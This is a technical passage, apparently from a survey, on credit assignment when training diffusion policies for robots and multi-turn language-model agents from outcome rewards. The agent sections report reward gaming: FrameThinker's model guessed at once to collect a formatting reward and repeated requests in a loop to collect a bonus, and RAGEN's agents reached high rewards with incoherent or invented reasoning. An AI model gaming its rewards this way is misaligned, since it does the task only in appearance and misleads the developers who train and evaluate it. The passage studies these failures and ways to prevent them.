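Suppose a robot arm has to fit a peg into a hole. Its policy plans the next few movements together, as an *action chunk*. It starts with a draft $a^K$ of pure noise. At each of $K$ steps, a neural network takes in the robot's observation $s$, the current draft and the step number, and estimates the noise in the draft. The policy removes part of that noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. It then sends the last draft, $a^0$, to the motors. Developers usually train the network by imitation first. They add noise to movements that people have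 demonstrated, and the network learns to predict the added noise.

Each step from one draft to the next has a known probability, given by a normal distribution (a bell curve):

$$\pi_\theta(a^k\mid a^{k+1},s)=\mathcal{N}\big(a^k;\ \mu_\theta(a^{k+1},k+1,s),\ \sigma_{k+1}^2 I\big).$$

At each denoising step, the network sets the mean $\mu_\theta$ of the next draft, and a fixed schedule sets the spread $\sigma$. The policy gradient needs only the probabilities of the steps the policy took, not the probability of the finished movement, which nobody can calculate because it would mean adding up the probabilities of every chain of drafts that could end in that movement. At each step, the gradient pushes the mean in the direction $(a^k-\mu_\theta)/\sigma^2$, multiplied by the advantage. If the mean for the gripper's sideways position was 0.30 and noise moved the draft to 0.34, a good result pulls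 the mean towards 0.34 and a bad one pushes it away.

A half-denoised movement means little to a human judge. Even half-finished images are hard for people to judge, although they can easily compare finished ones, as Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*. Diffusion policies are therefore an unusually clean example of internal steps trained from results alone.

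### A decision process inside a decision process

The standard way to do this for robots comes from Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (DPPO). Earlier researchers had treated the denoising of a single image as a sequence of decisions. Ren and colleagues put such a sequence inside every step of the robot's task, which gives a decision process with two layers:

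- The state is the pair $(s_t, a_t^{k+1})$, the robot's situation and its current draft.
- The decision is the next draft, $a_t^k$.
- While $k>0$, the world stands still and the reward is zero.
- At $k=0$ the robot carries out $a_t^0$ and collects the reward $R(s_t,a_t^0)$. The world moves to $s_{t+1}$, and the next draft starts from new noise.

A task with 100 action chunks and 20 denoising steps per chunk thus becomes a chain of 2,000 decisions. DPPO trains it with PPO. In its simplest form, the advantage of a denoising step is

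$$\hat A_{t,k}=\gamma_{\text{denoise}}^{\,k}\,\big(\text{return from } t-\hat V(s_t)\big).$$

The critic $\hat V$ looks at the robot's situation but not at the draft, so the bracket is the same for all the steps behind one action. Only the *denoising discount* $\gamma_{\text{denoise}}$ distinguishes them. With five steps, the weights are:

| Denoising step | $k$ | Discount 1 | Discount 0.8 | Discount 0.5 |
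|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (noisiest) | 4 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Fifth (gives the action) | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If an action has five denoising steps, an advantage of 2 and a discount of 0.5 per step, the last step gets a credit of 2 and the first about 0.13. The last two steps together get 77% of the total credit, compared with 40% without a discount.

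One network usually handles all the denoising steps, so when an early step and a late step need different changes to the same network weights, the discount gives the late step more influence. If each step had its own network, the discount would change how fast each step learns but not what it learns on average. Ren and colleagues describe the discount as a soft version of training only the last few steps. They also tried training only those steps, with a frozen copy of the network handling the early ones. Training the last 10 steps worked best overall, while training only 3 could slow learning and lower the final performance. The exact discount mattered less. A discount of 0.8 gave the fastest learning on two simulated walking tasks, the choice made no visible difference on a pick-and-place task, and 0.5 was slightly better on a harder insertion task.

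DPPO did better than policies that choose an action in one step and add noise to it, although other researchers had expected policy gradients to work badly with denoising because it makes the chain of decisions much longer. In one test, both kinds of policy learned in simulation to attach a leg to a tabletop and then controlled a real robot doing the same task. On the real robot, DPPO succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts. The one-step policy moved the robot jerkily and failed every time, though it had succeeded 88% of the time in simulation.

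Ren and colleagues think the denoising steps help the robot explore. A one-step policy explores by adding noise to a finished movement, whereas a diffusion policy adds noise to a draft and then cleans it up, so the movements it tries still resemble those that people demonstrated. This helped less when the robot needed to try something quite different, and DPPO had no clear advantage when training started from scratch. The researchers also examined the drafts during training on a simple obstacle course. The drafts still approached the final action gradually, rather than making the whole change in the first or last trained step.

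Later papers apply the two-layer process to other machines. *RL-100* (2025) uses a version of it for robot arms in the real world. *SCORP* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines it with group-relative advantages to coordinate several cars. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) applies DPPO to a humanoid that handles objects as it moves.

In *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (Li and Garcke, 2026), a robot plans five velocity commands at a time, carries out the first, and then plans again. Training assigns the advantage that follows from the first command to the denoising steps behind all five. The robot never carries out the other four, so they are closer to thoughts than to actions and can increase reward only by improving the first command. They seem to improve it, since the robot reached its goal in 90.6%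 of tests, against 86.2% for a version that planned one command at a time, though results on this benchmark vary with the random seed.

### What is half a movement worth?

A shared advantage gives the right update on average, for the same reason that GRPO's does, but the update is noisy. Suppose an early denoising step steers the gripper towards the correct side of an obstacle and a later one spoils the grip. The attempt fails, so training discourages both steps, even though the early one was good. DPPO's discount weakens the penalty for early steps, but by a fixed amount regardless of what those steps did.

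Sohal, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DIA* (short for Denoising Intermediate Advantage), estimate each step's contribution from the draft. They first train a set of networks to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after carrying out the finished action $a$. They then train another network to predict that value from an unfinished draft. Counting upwards from the noise $x_0$ to the finished action $x_K$, the value of a draft is

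$$V_j(s,x_j)=\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\mid s,x_j\big],$$

and the *inner advantage* of a step is the change in value that it brings:

$$A_j=V_{j+1}(s,x_{j+1})-V_j(s,x_j).$$

Suppose the value is 0.50 before a five-step chain begins, and 0.52, 0.80, 0.78, 0.79 and 0.80 after each step. If each step's credit is the change in value across it, the second step gets 0.28 and the others get between −0.02 and 0.02. An undiscounted shared advantage would give all five 0.30 on average. Sohal and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the two kinds of credit lead to the same average update, because the value of the current draft acts as a baseline and the effects of later steps average out to zero. Per-step credit therefore reduces the noise in the updates without changing the goal of training.

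In practice the values are estimates, so DIA keeps the ordinary advantage and adds the inner one at half its typical size. It was tested only in simulation, on four sets of tasks. Robot arms lift, sort and insert objects in Robomimic, assemble furniture in FurnitureBench, and do four chores in one attempt in Franka Kitchen. D3IL Avoid is an obstacle course. Success rates are in brackets where the researchers gave them.

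| Task | DPPO | DIA |
|---|---|---|
| Robomimic, lifting a cube | 265.9 (100%) | 273.6 (100%) |
| Robomimic, two-armed transport | 356.1 (90%) | 438.5 (91%) |
| FurnitureBench, table leg | 203.2 (79%) | 227.1 (82%) |
| FurnitureBench, lamp | 447.0 (35%) | 538.4 (47%) |
| Kitchen, full sequence in every demonstration | 3.99 of 4 | 3.97 of 4 |
| Kitchen, full sequence in 17 of about 550 | 3.30 of 4 | 3.79 of 4 |
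| Kitchen, full sequence in none | 3.00 of 4 | 3.71 of 4 |
| Avoid, first variant | 94.5 | 99.4 |

The gains were largest on long tasks, and the kitchen task that DPPO had almost solved showed no gain. In Robomimic, the robot earns a point for every time step in which the task is complete, so a higher score at the same success rate means it finished sooner. On the transport task, the median time to finish fell by 21%. Each round of training took only 2–5% longer.

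Control experiments on the transport task suggest that the content of the inner advantage improves training. DIA reached a training reward of 375, compared with 318 for DPPO. Replacing the changes in value with random numbers of the same size lowered the reward to 299. Treating both layers as one long chain with a single critic gave 235. That critic has to predict the effects of a half-finished draft despite the randomness in the drafts of later actions, which have little to do with the current one.

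DIA also moved policies farther from their original behaviour than DPPO did. In one run on the obstacle course, the imitation-trained policy always passed the first obstacle on the right. After seven rounds of training with DIA it passed on the left in 24 of 50 attempts, and after nine rounds in all 50. With DPPO it kept to the right throughout. On the kitchen task where no demonstration contained the full sequence, DIA completed all four chores in 69% of attempts by recombining pieces of different demonstrations, while DPPO never completed all four. Less noisy credit may let a small but consistent preference for a new route build up faster, though the experiments don't isolate the cause. Moving away from the demonstrations helped here because the simulator checked success directly, but with a flawed reward DIA would move a policy farther in the wrong direction.

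### Preferences between finished pictures and movements

When the reward comes from people's preferences, most of the methods come from image generation, where the finished picture takes the place of the robot's action. Diffusion-DPO adapts the DPO loss to a chain of $T$ denoising steps. For step $t$, let $d_t$ be the log-probability that the model has gained over the reference model on the preferred image's step, minus its gain on the rejected image's step. DPO for whole chains would use the sum of all the $d_t$, which takes a great deal of memory. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes the way round this, which uses Jensen's inequality. Because $-\log\sigma$ is a convex function,

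$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t} d_t\Big)\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_{t}-\log\sigma\big(\beta T d_t\big).$$

The right-hand side treats each step separately, so the algorithm can train on one randomly chosen step at a time. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the algorithm chooses steps uniformly, which weights them equally. Diffusion-DPO creates the noisy drafts by adding noise to the two finished images, so the preference between the images trains steps that weren't used to generate them. The model learns to remove the noise better than the reference model does from the preferred image, and worse than the reference model does from the rejected one.

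D3PO, a method by Yang, Tao and colleagues, instead uses the drafts that the model produced, a difference also noted in the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024). The researchers estimated that training on a whole chain at once would need more than 100 gigabytes of graphics memory, so D3PO also applies the loss one step at a time. It assumes that every step behind the preferred image was better than the matching step behind the other, which the researchers compare to giving every move in a won game a reward of 1. This assumption is false for some steps, since people can prefer a picture despite a badly drawn hand, but such errors can average out over many pairs. In a test of how well pictures matched their descriptions, people chose D3PO's picture 55.7% of the time and the original model's 14.7% of the time, with the remaining choices split between two other methods.

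Yang, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference*, give early denoising steps more weight than later ones instead of weighting them all equally. They assume that each step has a hidden reward $r_t$ and that the quality of a chain is the sum $\sum_t\gamma^t r_t$, where $t$ counts from the *start* of denoising. With their $\gamma$ of 0.9 and 50 steps, the first ten steps get about 65% of the weight. They favor the early steps because these fix the outline of a picture, and people check the shapes before the details.

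They compared this with equal weights on 3,200 new prompts. The score from HPSv2, a model of people's preferences, rose from 27.12 for the original model to 29.04 with equal weights and 30.09 with early steps emphasised. A higher score was expected because HPSv2 had also supplied the training preferences, but people also preferred the early-weighted model's pictures to the equal-weighted model's 65.1% of the time. When the prompt was for a green rabbit, the early-weighted model's prediction of the final picture was recognisable by the third or fifth step, while the other models' predictions still looked more like a mouse. Because the loss favoured the early steps, training on judgements of finished pictures had changed the order in which the model worked out the picture.

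*FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on people's preferences and then uses it to train a robot's diffusion policy. Every denoising step behind an action chunk gets the same reward. In the experiments, a person compared single moments, such as two positions of the gripper, and 1,024 comparisons were enough for each task. If people compared whole trajectories instead, each judgment would cover far more. With eight movements and 50 denoising steps per chunk, an attempt of 200 movements contains 1,250 denoising steps. The reward model divides the judgment among the moments of the attempt, and the denoising steps behind each chunk all receive that chunk's part. In driving, Bai and colleagues' TrajHF uses human feedback to train planned trajectories towards different driving styles.

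Chen and colleagues trained a robot to prefer neatly stacked blocks. This reduced the final gap between the blocks' centres from 3.9 to 0.9 centimetres and raised the success rate from 88% to 92%. In another task, the robot had to push a block while keeping its tool out of a forbidden zone. Success fell from 98% to 90%, and attempts took about twice as long because of the detour. The learned reward covered only the zone, not the pushing, so training needed a KL penalty to keep the robot from forgetting the original task. Performance dropped sharply when the penalty was weak.

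That penalty is meant to keep the robot's movements near the original ones. But nobody can calculate the divergence between two sets of finished movements, so Chen and colleagues use an upper bound, the sum of the divergences at every denoising step. This sum restricts the internal steps directly, so it would penalize even a policy that made exactly the same movements through different drafts.

### Why do two methods weight early steps in opposite directions?

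DPPO gives early denoising steps less credit than later ones, while Yang, Chen and Zhou give them more. Both methods discount later rewards, and part of the difference comes from where each method puts the reward. With the steps numbered from 1 to $K$, starting with the noise, a single reward $R$ that arrives after the last step has a discounted value of $\gamma^{K-i}R$ at step $i$, which is smallest for the first step. If each step has its own reward, the discounted total is $\sum_i\gamma^{i-1}r_i$, which gives the first step the most weight. With five steps and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.8, the weights rise from 0.41 to 1 in the first case and fall from 1 to 0.41 in the second.

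The methods also rest on different assumptions about which steps need to change. DPPO's discount favours late steps, which make the fine adjustments, so it suits a robot that already makes roughly the right movement but needs to be more precise. Emphasising early steps suits a model that gets the overall composition wrong, because late steps can't easily turn a mouse into a rabbit. The evidence for emphasising early steps is stronger, at least in the setting where it was tested. Yang, Chen and Zhou found a clear gain over equal weights, while Ren and colleagues found only small and mixed effects from DPPO's discount. But both teams compared equal weights only with discounts in their own preferred direction, so their tests don't show how well the opposite direction would have worked.

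An experiment by Sohal and colleagues shows that a robot's early steps can matter too. On the obstacle course, they took the policy that was about to switch from right to left and generated 400 actions in the same situation, all from the same initial draft. They then compared the learned values of the drafts that would end up farther left with those of the rest. The gap between the two groups was zero at first, 0.56 after four of the ten trained steps and 0.99 at the end. More than half of the gap therefore appeared in the first four steps, yet a discount of 0.8 would give each of them only 13% to 26% of the last step's credit. This was one situation in one training run, and the network exaggerated the difference, since the gap in the estimated values of the finished actions was only 0.36. Still, the experiment shows how a fixed schedule can give little credit to the steps that determine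 a robot's route.

### What carries over to written reasoning?

Assigning credit to denoising steps is much like assigning credit to the tokens in a reasoning trace. DIA's inner advantage corresponds to the change in expected success that a token-level critic estimates. The prediction is easier for a robot because the critic only has to estimate the value of one short action, at most a few dozen steps away.

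The number of denoising steps is usually fixed in advance, so the policy doesn't control when denoising stops and can't pad the chain. Dividing the update by length would therefore scale it equally for every chain. A fixed number of steps also gives each position a stable role, from rough outline to fine detail, which is why weighting steps by their position can make sense. Position is a less reliable guide to a token's role in a reasoning trace, where the 500th token might state the key idea or be the word "the".

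Each denoising step also replaces the previous draft, and after the robot moves, the next chunk starts from fresh noise. By contrast, an agent's written reasoning usually stays in its context, where a remark can influence an action many turns later. A critic like DIA's, which covers only the steps up to the end of the current action, would not account for that influence.

Drafts are lists of continuous numbers, so they can be trained without trying random variations and rewarding the ones that turn out well. If a critic's estimates show which small change to an action would raise its value, the algorithm can adjust the denoising network in that direction. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *D2 Actor Critic*, do this because they consider policy gradients too noisy for diffusion policies, and they reduce the problem to training single denoising steps. Words can't be adjusted this way directly,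 because no small change turns "time zone" into "leap year".

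## What happens to written reasoning in agents trained over many turns?

When an agent is rewarded only once, after many turns of reasoning and action, a good result may depend little on any particular thought. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models this way and tracked what happened to their reasoning.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion parameters for three simple games and 3 billion for a simulated online shop. At each turn the model wrote some reasoning and then its actions, for at most five turns and ten actions. PPO or GRPO then trained the reasoning and actions together on the reward for the whole attempt. Bandit, the simplest game, has one turn, in which the model chooses between two options named after jobs, such as Teacher and Engineer. It has to work out from the names which option is the riskier, higher-reward one. In Sokoban,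 the model pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Frozen Lake, it crosses a slippery grid with holes in it.

The team also trained models that acted without reasoning first:

| Trained on | Tested on | Success with reasoning | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Bandit with new job names | 100% | 81.3% |
| Bandit | Bandit with the pay-offs reversed | 67.6% | 56.3% |
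| Sokoban | Sokoban | 21.5% | 20.7% |
| Sokoban | Sokoban with a new vocabulary | 18.8% | 26.2% |
| Sokoban | Frozen Lake | 19.9% | 19.5% |

Reasoning clearly helped in the one-turn game, but in Sokoban the model did about as well without it. The reasoning in Sokoban also shrank over 200 training steps, from about 307 tokens per response to 90. Wang and colleagues suspect that a delayed reward can't separate coherent reasoning from lucky trial and error, and they found attempts that earned high rewards despite incoherent or invented reasoning. They also suggest that a game with so few possible actions may not need much thought.

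The shrinkage itself is weak evidence that reasoning had stopped mattering. In Bandit, the reasoning shrank by about the same proportion, from 66 tokens to 18, and still improved the results. The stronger evidence is that removing the reasoning in Sokoban barely hurt the results.

Training in these games also tended to break down. Early in Bandit, the models discussed in varied ways what the job names might imply, but later they repeated fixed phrases, which the team named the *Echo Trap*. Before training broke down, the rewards for different attempts at the same task often became more alike. In Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread of rewards dropped sharply at around step 40, and the average reward collapsed at around step 90. Training only on the half of the tasks with the most varied rewards prevented the collapse.

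### Varied reasoning that would fit any task

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, describes a failure called *template collapse*, which is harder to spot than repeated phrases. For example, our repair agent might start every job by writing that it will read the code, find the cause and make a small change. Because it words this differently each time, its reasoning looks varied, but the same reasoning would suit any bug.

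Developers often monitor reasoning with *entropy*, a measure of how varied or unpredictable something is. Let $X$ be everything in the model's context before it reasons, and let $Z$ be the reasoning it then writes. The total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X).$$

The *conditional entropy* $H(Z\mid X)$ measures how much the model's reasoning $Z$ varies across repeated attempts at the same input $X$. The *mutual information* $I(X;Z)$ measures how much one can infer about the input from the reasoning. In template collapse, $I(X;Z)$ is low while $H(Z\mid X)$ stays high.

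Suppose there are eight equally likely tasks, and the agent has four equally likely traces for each, with no trace shared between tasks. The 32 traces have 5 bits of entropy, of which 3 identify the task and 2 are variation within a task. If the agent instead picks uniformly from all 32 traces whatever the task, the total is still 5 bits, but all 5 are now variation within a task, and the trace no longer identifies the task. A developer who tracks $H(Z\mid X)$, the entropy of the trace given the task, would see it rise from 2 bits to 5 and might think the reasoning had become richer.

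Nobody can calculate the mutual information exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a matching test. They take a batch of prompts and several traces for each, and compute the probability the model assigns to every trace after every prompt. If the reasoning depends on the input, a trace should usually be most probable after the prompt that produced it. With 64 prompts, guessing would find the right one 1.56% of the time, and the test would do no better on traces from a fully collapsed model. A second version measures how much more probable a trace is after its own prompt than after the average prompt in the batch.

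In a 3-billion-parameter model trained without any countermeasure, scores on the matching test fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across many runs with different training settings, mutual information was a moderately useful indicator of success, with a rank correlation of +0.39 for the best measure. The entropy measures were slightly misleading, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.14.

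There were large exceptions, however. In one set of Sokoban runs, the most successful model solved 45% of puzzles, but the test matched only 36% of its traces to the right prompt. Another model solved 16% of puzzles, and the test matched 91% of its traces. The test can detect reasoning that has stopped responding to the task, but a high score doesn't show that the reasoning is good, because a model can pass by copying details from the prompt and then reasoning badly about them.

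### When every attempt scores alike

Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to prompts on which all attempts get nearly the same reward. The reward's contribution to the update is the average of $A\,s$, where $A$ is an attempt's reward minus the average for that prompt and $s$ is the direction in weight space that makes the attempt more likely. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\mid x\big]}.$$

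With rewards of 0 or 1, the first factor is largest when half the attempts pass and zero when all pass or all fail.

The KL penalty and the *entropy bonus* also push on the model, but neither depends on the reward. Many developers add an entropy bonus to stop a model from settling on one way of responding too soon. When all the attempts at a prompt get the same score, only these two forces remain. *RAGEN-2* sorted prompts into six groups by how much their rewards varied, and measured the forces separately. The push from the reward grew with the variance, while the push from the KL penalty and entropy bonus stayed about the same. According to the paper, the KL and entropy terms treat every trace the same way regardless of its prompt, so when they dominate, traces differ less from prompt to prompt.

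This explanation fits the entropy bonus well. The change in mutual information equals the change in total entropy minus the change in entropy within each prompt, so a bonus that raises only the entropy within each prompt lowers the mutual information, as in the example with 32 traces.

The KL penalty fits less well, because it pulls the policy towards a reference model whose reasoning usually depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues themselves prove that a policy close enough to the reference model must have similar mutual information, and in one of their comparisons a KL penalty helped keep mutual information stable. So a KL penalty may stop reasoning from becoming more specific to the task, but it shouldn't make the reasoning much less specific than it was at the start.

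The account also changes under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This cancels the shrinking factor in the bound unless all the rewards are exactly equal. If the small differences between rewards come from luck, the prompt produces a large, noisy update instead of a small one.

### Training on prompts whose results differ

The remedy in *RAGEN-2* is to skip the uninformative prompts. Before each update, the algorithm ranks the prompts by the variance of their rewards and keeps the top ones until they account for 90% of the total variance. If four of eight prompts have variances of 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.05 and the other four have zero variance, it keeps the first three. The number of prompts kept depends on the batch rather than being fixed in advance.

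The table gives the 3-billion-parameter model's highest success rate during training, without and with filtering. Countdown is a number puzzle, MetaMathQA is a set of mathematics questions, and DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Algorithm | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
| DAPO | 16.2% → 21.3% | 66.8% → 68.9% | 90.8% → 93.6% | 95.7% → 97.3% |
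| GRPO | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1% → 11.7% | 23.2% → 23.8% | 91.2% → 92.6% | 96.5% → 97.9% |

Filtering helped most in Sokoban, while the mathematics tasks left little room for improvement. Filtering also cut the time per training step by 26–41% in one set of runs, because each update used fewer attempts. It helped little with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, although the bound above applies most directly to that method.

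To test whether reward variance causes the difference, Wang and colleagues trained four Sokoban models, each on a different quarter of the prompts. The models trained on the two quarters with the most varied rewards solved 21.1% and 19.5% of puzzles, while the other two solved 10.7% and 11.0%. The mutual-information score fell steadily from 0.95 for the quarter with the most varied rewards to 0.73 for the quarter with the least. This is good evidence that a model learns more from prompts with varied rewards. But we would expect the same result even if the KL penalty and entropy bonus did no harm, because a model can't learn from the rewards on a prompt where every attempt scores the same.

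Better performance didn't always come with more specific reasoning, either. In another experiment, the team kept every prompt but trained only on the best and worst attempts at each one. The success rate rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, but the mutual-information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

Filtering also stops helping when rewards vary mostly by luck. In more slippery versions of Frozen Lake, it helped when up to half of the moves were random, but not when 80% or more were.

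### Agents that answer at once, and agents that won't stop

An agent trained on results can also change how many turns it takes. Sarch, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning*, trained models to answer questions about pictures. At each turn, the model writes a thought, then either answers or picks a point in the picture and gets an enlarged view of the area around it. The models first imitated examples with several turns, but during the reinforcement learning that followed, they soon stopped zooming and answered in one turn.

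The team prevented this with a bonus of 0.2 for each new point at least 10 pixels from all earlier ones, up to four times. On a test of small details in large pictures, the 3-billion-parameter model got 81.2% right with the bonus and 78.0% without it. A version that couldn't zoom got 79.1%. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so zooming may have helped only slightly. That may also be why the model stopped zooming, since each extra turn risks breaking the required format.

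He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *FrameThinker*, found that paying for turns can go badly wrong. Their 7-billion-parameter model answers questions about long videos and can ask to see more frames. They tried several rewards:

- A reward for correct formatting, about as large as the one for a right answer, made the model stop asking for frames. It could collect the formatting reward safely by guessing at once.
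- A bonus for every request, whatever the final answer, led the model to repeat the same simple request in a loop, and its reasoning turned into repetitive text.
- A bonus for each additional turn increased the number of turns at first. Then training became unstable and the reasoning degraded into meaningless statements, even when only correct answers earned the bonus.

In the end the team gave a bonus reward for useful types of request only when the final answer was right. Some attempts still reached the right answer despite illogical behaviour, such as deciding to look at one part of the video and then requesting another. They therefore added a program that compares the reasoning with the requests and sets the reward to zero if the two don't match.

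The bonus for zooming probably worked because the model couldn't earn it by repeating itself. Each point had to be new, and the total could not exceed 0.8. A bonus for every turn, by contrast, rewards a useless turn as much as a useful one.

### Better recoveries instead of better steps

An agent can keep using many turns and succeed more often without making better individual decisions. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO training. They put both versions in the same situations and sampled 16 next actions from each. They scored each move in Frozen Lake by its exact value, and the code at each step of DeepCoder-MT, a programming task, by the share of tests it passed.

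| | Frozen Lake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in which the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, just after an error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Final success after an error, original model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Final success after an error, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

Overall, the trained model's next action was no better than the original model's, and perhaps slightly worse. The trained model did better after errors and late in an attempt. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average score of a single step fell by 0.097.

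A judge who sees only the result gives the same score to an agent that avoids a mistake and one that makes the mistake and then repairs it, as attempt A did after blaming time zones. But repairs take extra turns. When Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, the trained models' lead shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed. Recovery also doesn't help with a mistake that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database.

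The trained model's individual actions were not very unusual for the original model, but its whole successful attempts were. Training seems to have made the model better at combining ordinary steps into a long attempt. The team scored only actions, so we can't tell from these results whether the reasoning before each action got better or worse.

### Giving each turn its own reward

If one reward for a whole attempt is too coarse, developers can reward each turn for something a program can check. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons and searches Wikipedia in its first turn, then answers the question in its second. Besides the reward for a correct answer, the model could earn rewards for a search that ran properly and for search results that contained the answer.

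In their version of GRPO, each turn gets its own advantage. If $A^I$ is the advantage of the search relative to the other searches in the group, and $A^O$ is the advantage of the final answer, the two turns get

$$A_1 = A^I + \alpha A^O, \qquad A_2 = A^O,$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a good search ($A^I = 1$) comes before a wrong answer ($A^O = -1$), and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The tokens in the search turn get 0.5 and those in the answer turn get −1, so training encourages the search and discourages the answer.

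The untrained chat model answered 15.6% of the validation questions correctly. After training with a reward for the final answer only, the model got none right and no longer made successful searches. Accuracy reached 33.5% when training used the sum of the search rewards and the final reward, and 50.1% when each turn had its own advantage. The comparison between these last two models is the most informative because they could earn the same rewards and differed only in how credit was divided.

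The method is hard to extend to long tasks. It samples a group of continuations at each turn to compare actions fairly, so five turns with groups of 16 would need $16^4$, or 65,536, attempts. The PPO version avoids this branching by using a critic.

Critics also have trouble with long attempts. With no discounting and $\lambda=1$, a critic learns to predict the same final reward at every turn. *WEIR* (2026) argues that with these settings, a critic that reads the whole history memorises the surface wording of the reasoning instead of learning which decisions were useful. The PPO experiments in *RAGEN-2* used the same settings, which may be one reason their critic didn't prevent template collapse.

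Finer credit assignment also depends on scoring the steps well. In Frozen Lake, Zhu and colleagues rewarded each move by its exact value, and performance fell much less when turns were limited. On a benchmark of tool calls, where no exact score exists, two methods that estimate the value of steps did no better than GRPO when turns were limited.

### Comparing decisions that changed the result

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, look for single decisions at which a different choice leads to success. Their method, CSO, starts with the failed attempts of an 8-billion-parameter agent:

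1. At each step, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposes five alternatives.
2. The same stronger model scores the agent's original step and the alternatives from 0 to 1. A step becomes a candidate if the original scores below 0.45 and an alternative scores above 0.65.
3. The algorithm inserts the alternative, and the small agent finishes the task by itself.
4. If the agent now succeeds, the alternative and the original step become a preferred and a rejected example for DPO.

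A step can include both reasoning and a tool call, so each pair trains the two together. Unlike DPO on whole attempts, CSO leaves the rest of the failed attempt alone, including any good reasoning in it.

The researchers tested the agent on 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and several steps of reasoning. CSO raised its accuracy from 35.9% to 49.5%. DPO on whole attempts and DPO on every step with the stronger model's scores both reached 38.9%. Over several rounds of training, CSO kept its gains, while the agent trained on whole attempts improved at first but had fallen below its starting level on the easiest questions by the third round.

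Checking the result mattered more than having many examples. The method reached 49.5% with 671 pairs when it included the third step, verification, but only 43.6% with 4,126 pairs when it didn't. Verification also took fairly little computation, as preparing the data used about 19% more additional tokens than scoring every step.

Some of the improvement came from the stronger model's knowledge. When the preferred steps came from the small agent's own successes instead, accuracy rose only about half as much, to 42.7%. A single success after a change also doesn't prove that the change caused it. CSO doesn't check whether the agent would have succeeded on a second try from the original step. PROVER, described earlier, samples continuations from both sides of a decision, which gives a fairer estimate of the decision's effect but takes more computation.

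### Do larger agents lose their reasoning too?

Most of this evidence comes from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the agents in the two RAGEN papers took at most five turns. The software agents that Zhang describes took about 64 turns, and we can't simply extrapolate to them. A longer attempt gives a weaker signal about each thought, but a stronger model starts with more useful reasoning, so its successes depend on that reasoning more often.

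In Wang and colleagues' tests, the benefit of filtering didn't clearly depend on model size. With PPO, the average gain was between 4 and 7 points for Qwen2.5 models at every size tested from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. This suggests that uninformative prompts aren't a problem only for the smallest models, though a gain from filtering is only indirect evidence of template collapse.

Newer work also describes agents with the opposite problem, which is that they reason too much. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) tries to train a 9-billion-parameter model from the more recent Qwen3.5 series to reason less on tasks such as online shopping and web research. The method looks through successful attempts for reasoning the agent didn't need. It excludes those tokens from the GRPO update but still trains the actions that followed, and it teaches the model to end its reasoning early on such turns.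 So agents of this kind don't always stop reasoning on their own when they could.

Frontier agents, which companies train at far larger scale, also write long reasoning, so the shrinkage in Sokoban is not an inevitable result of training over many turns. But length doesn't rule out template collapse, since a long trace can be as generic as a short one. The matching test could help settle this, but it requires the probability of each trace after many different prompts, which outsiders usually can't obtain for a closed model.

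## Does rewarding only the answer make the reasoning correct and necessary?

In the simplest case, a model gets a question, writes its reasoning, gives one answer, and earns a reward if the answer is right. Unlike an agent that acts over many turns, it has no later turn in which to recover from bad reasoning. When a program checks the answer, researchers call this setup reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

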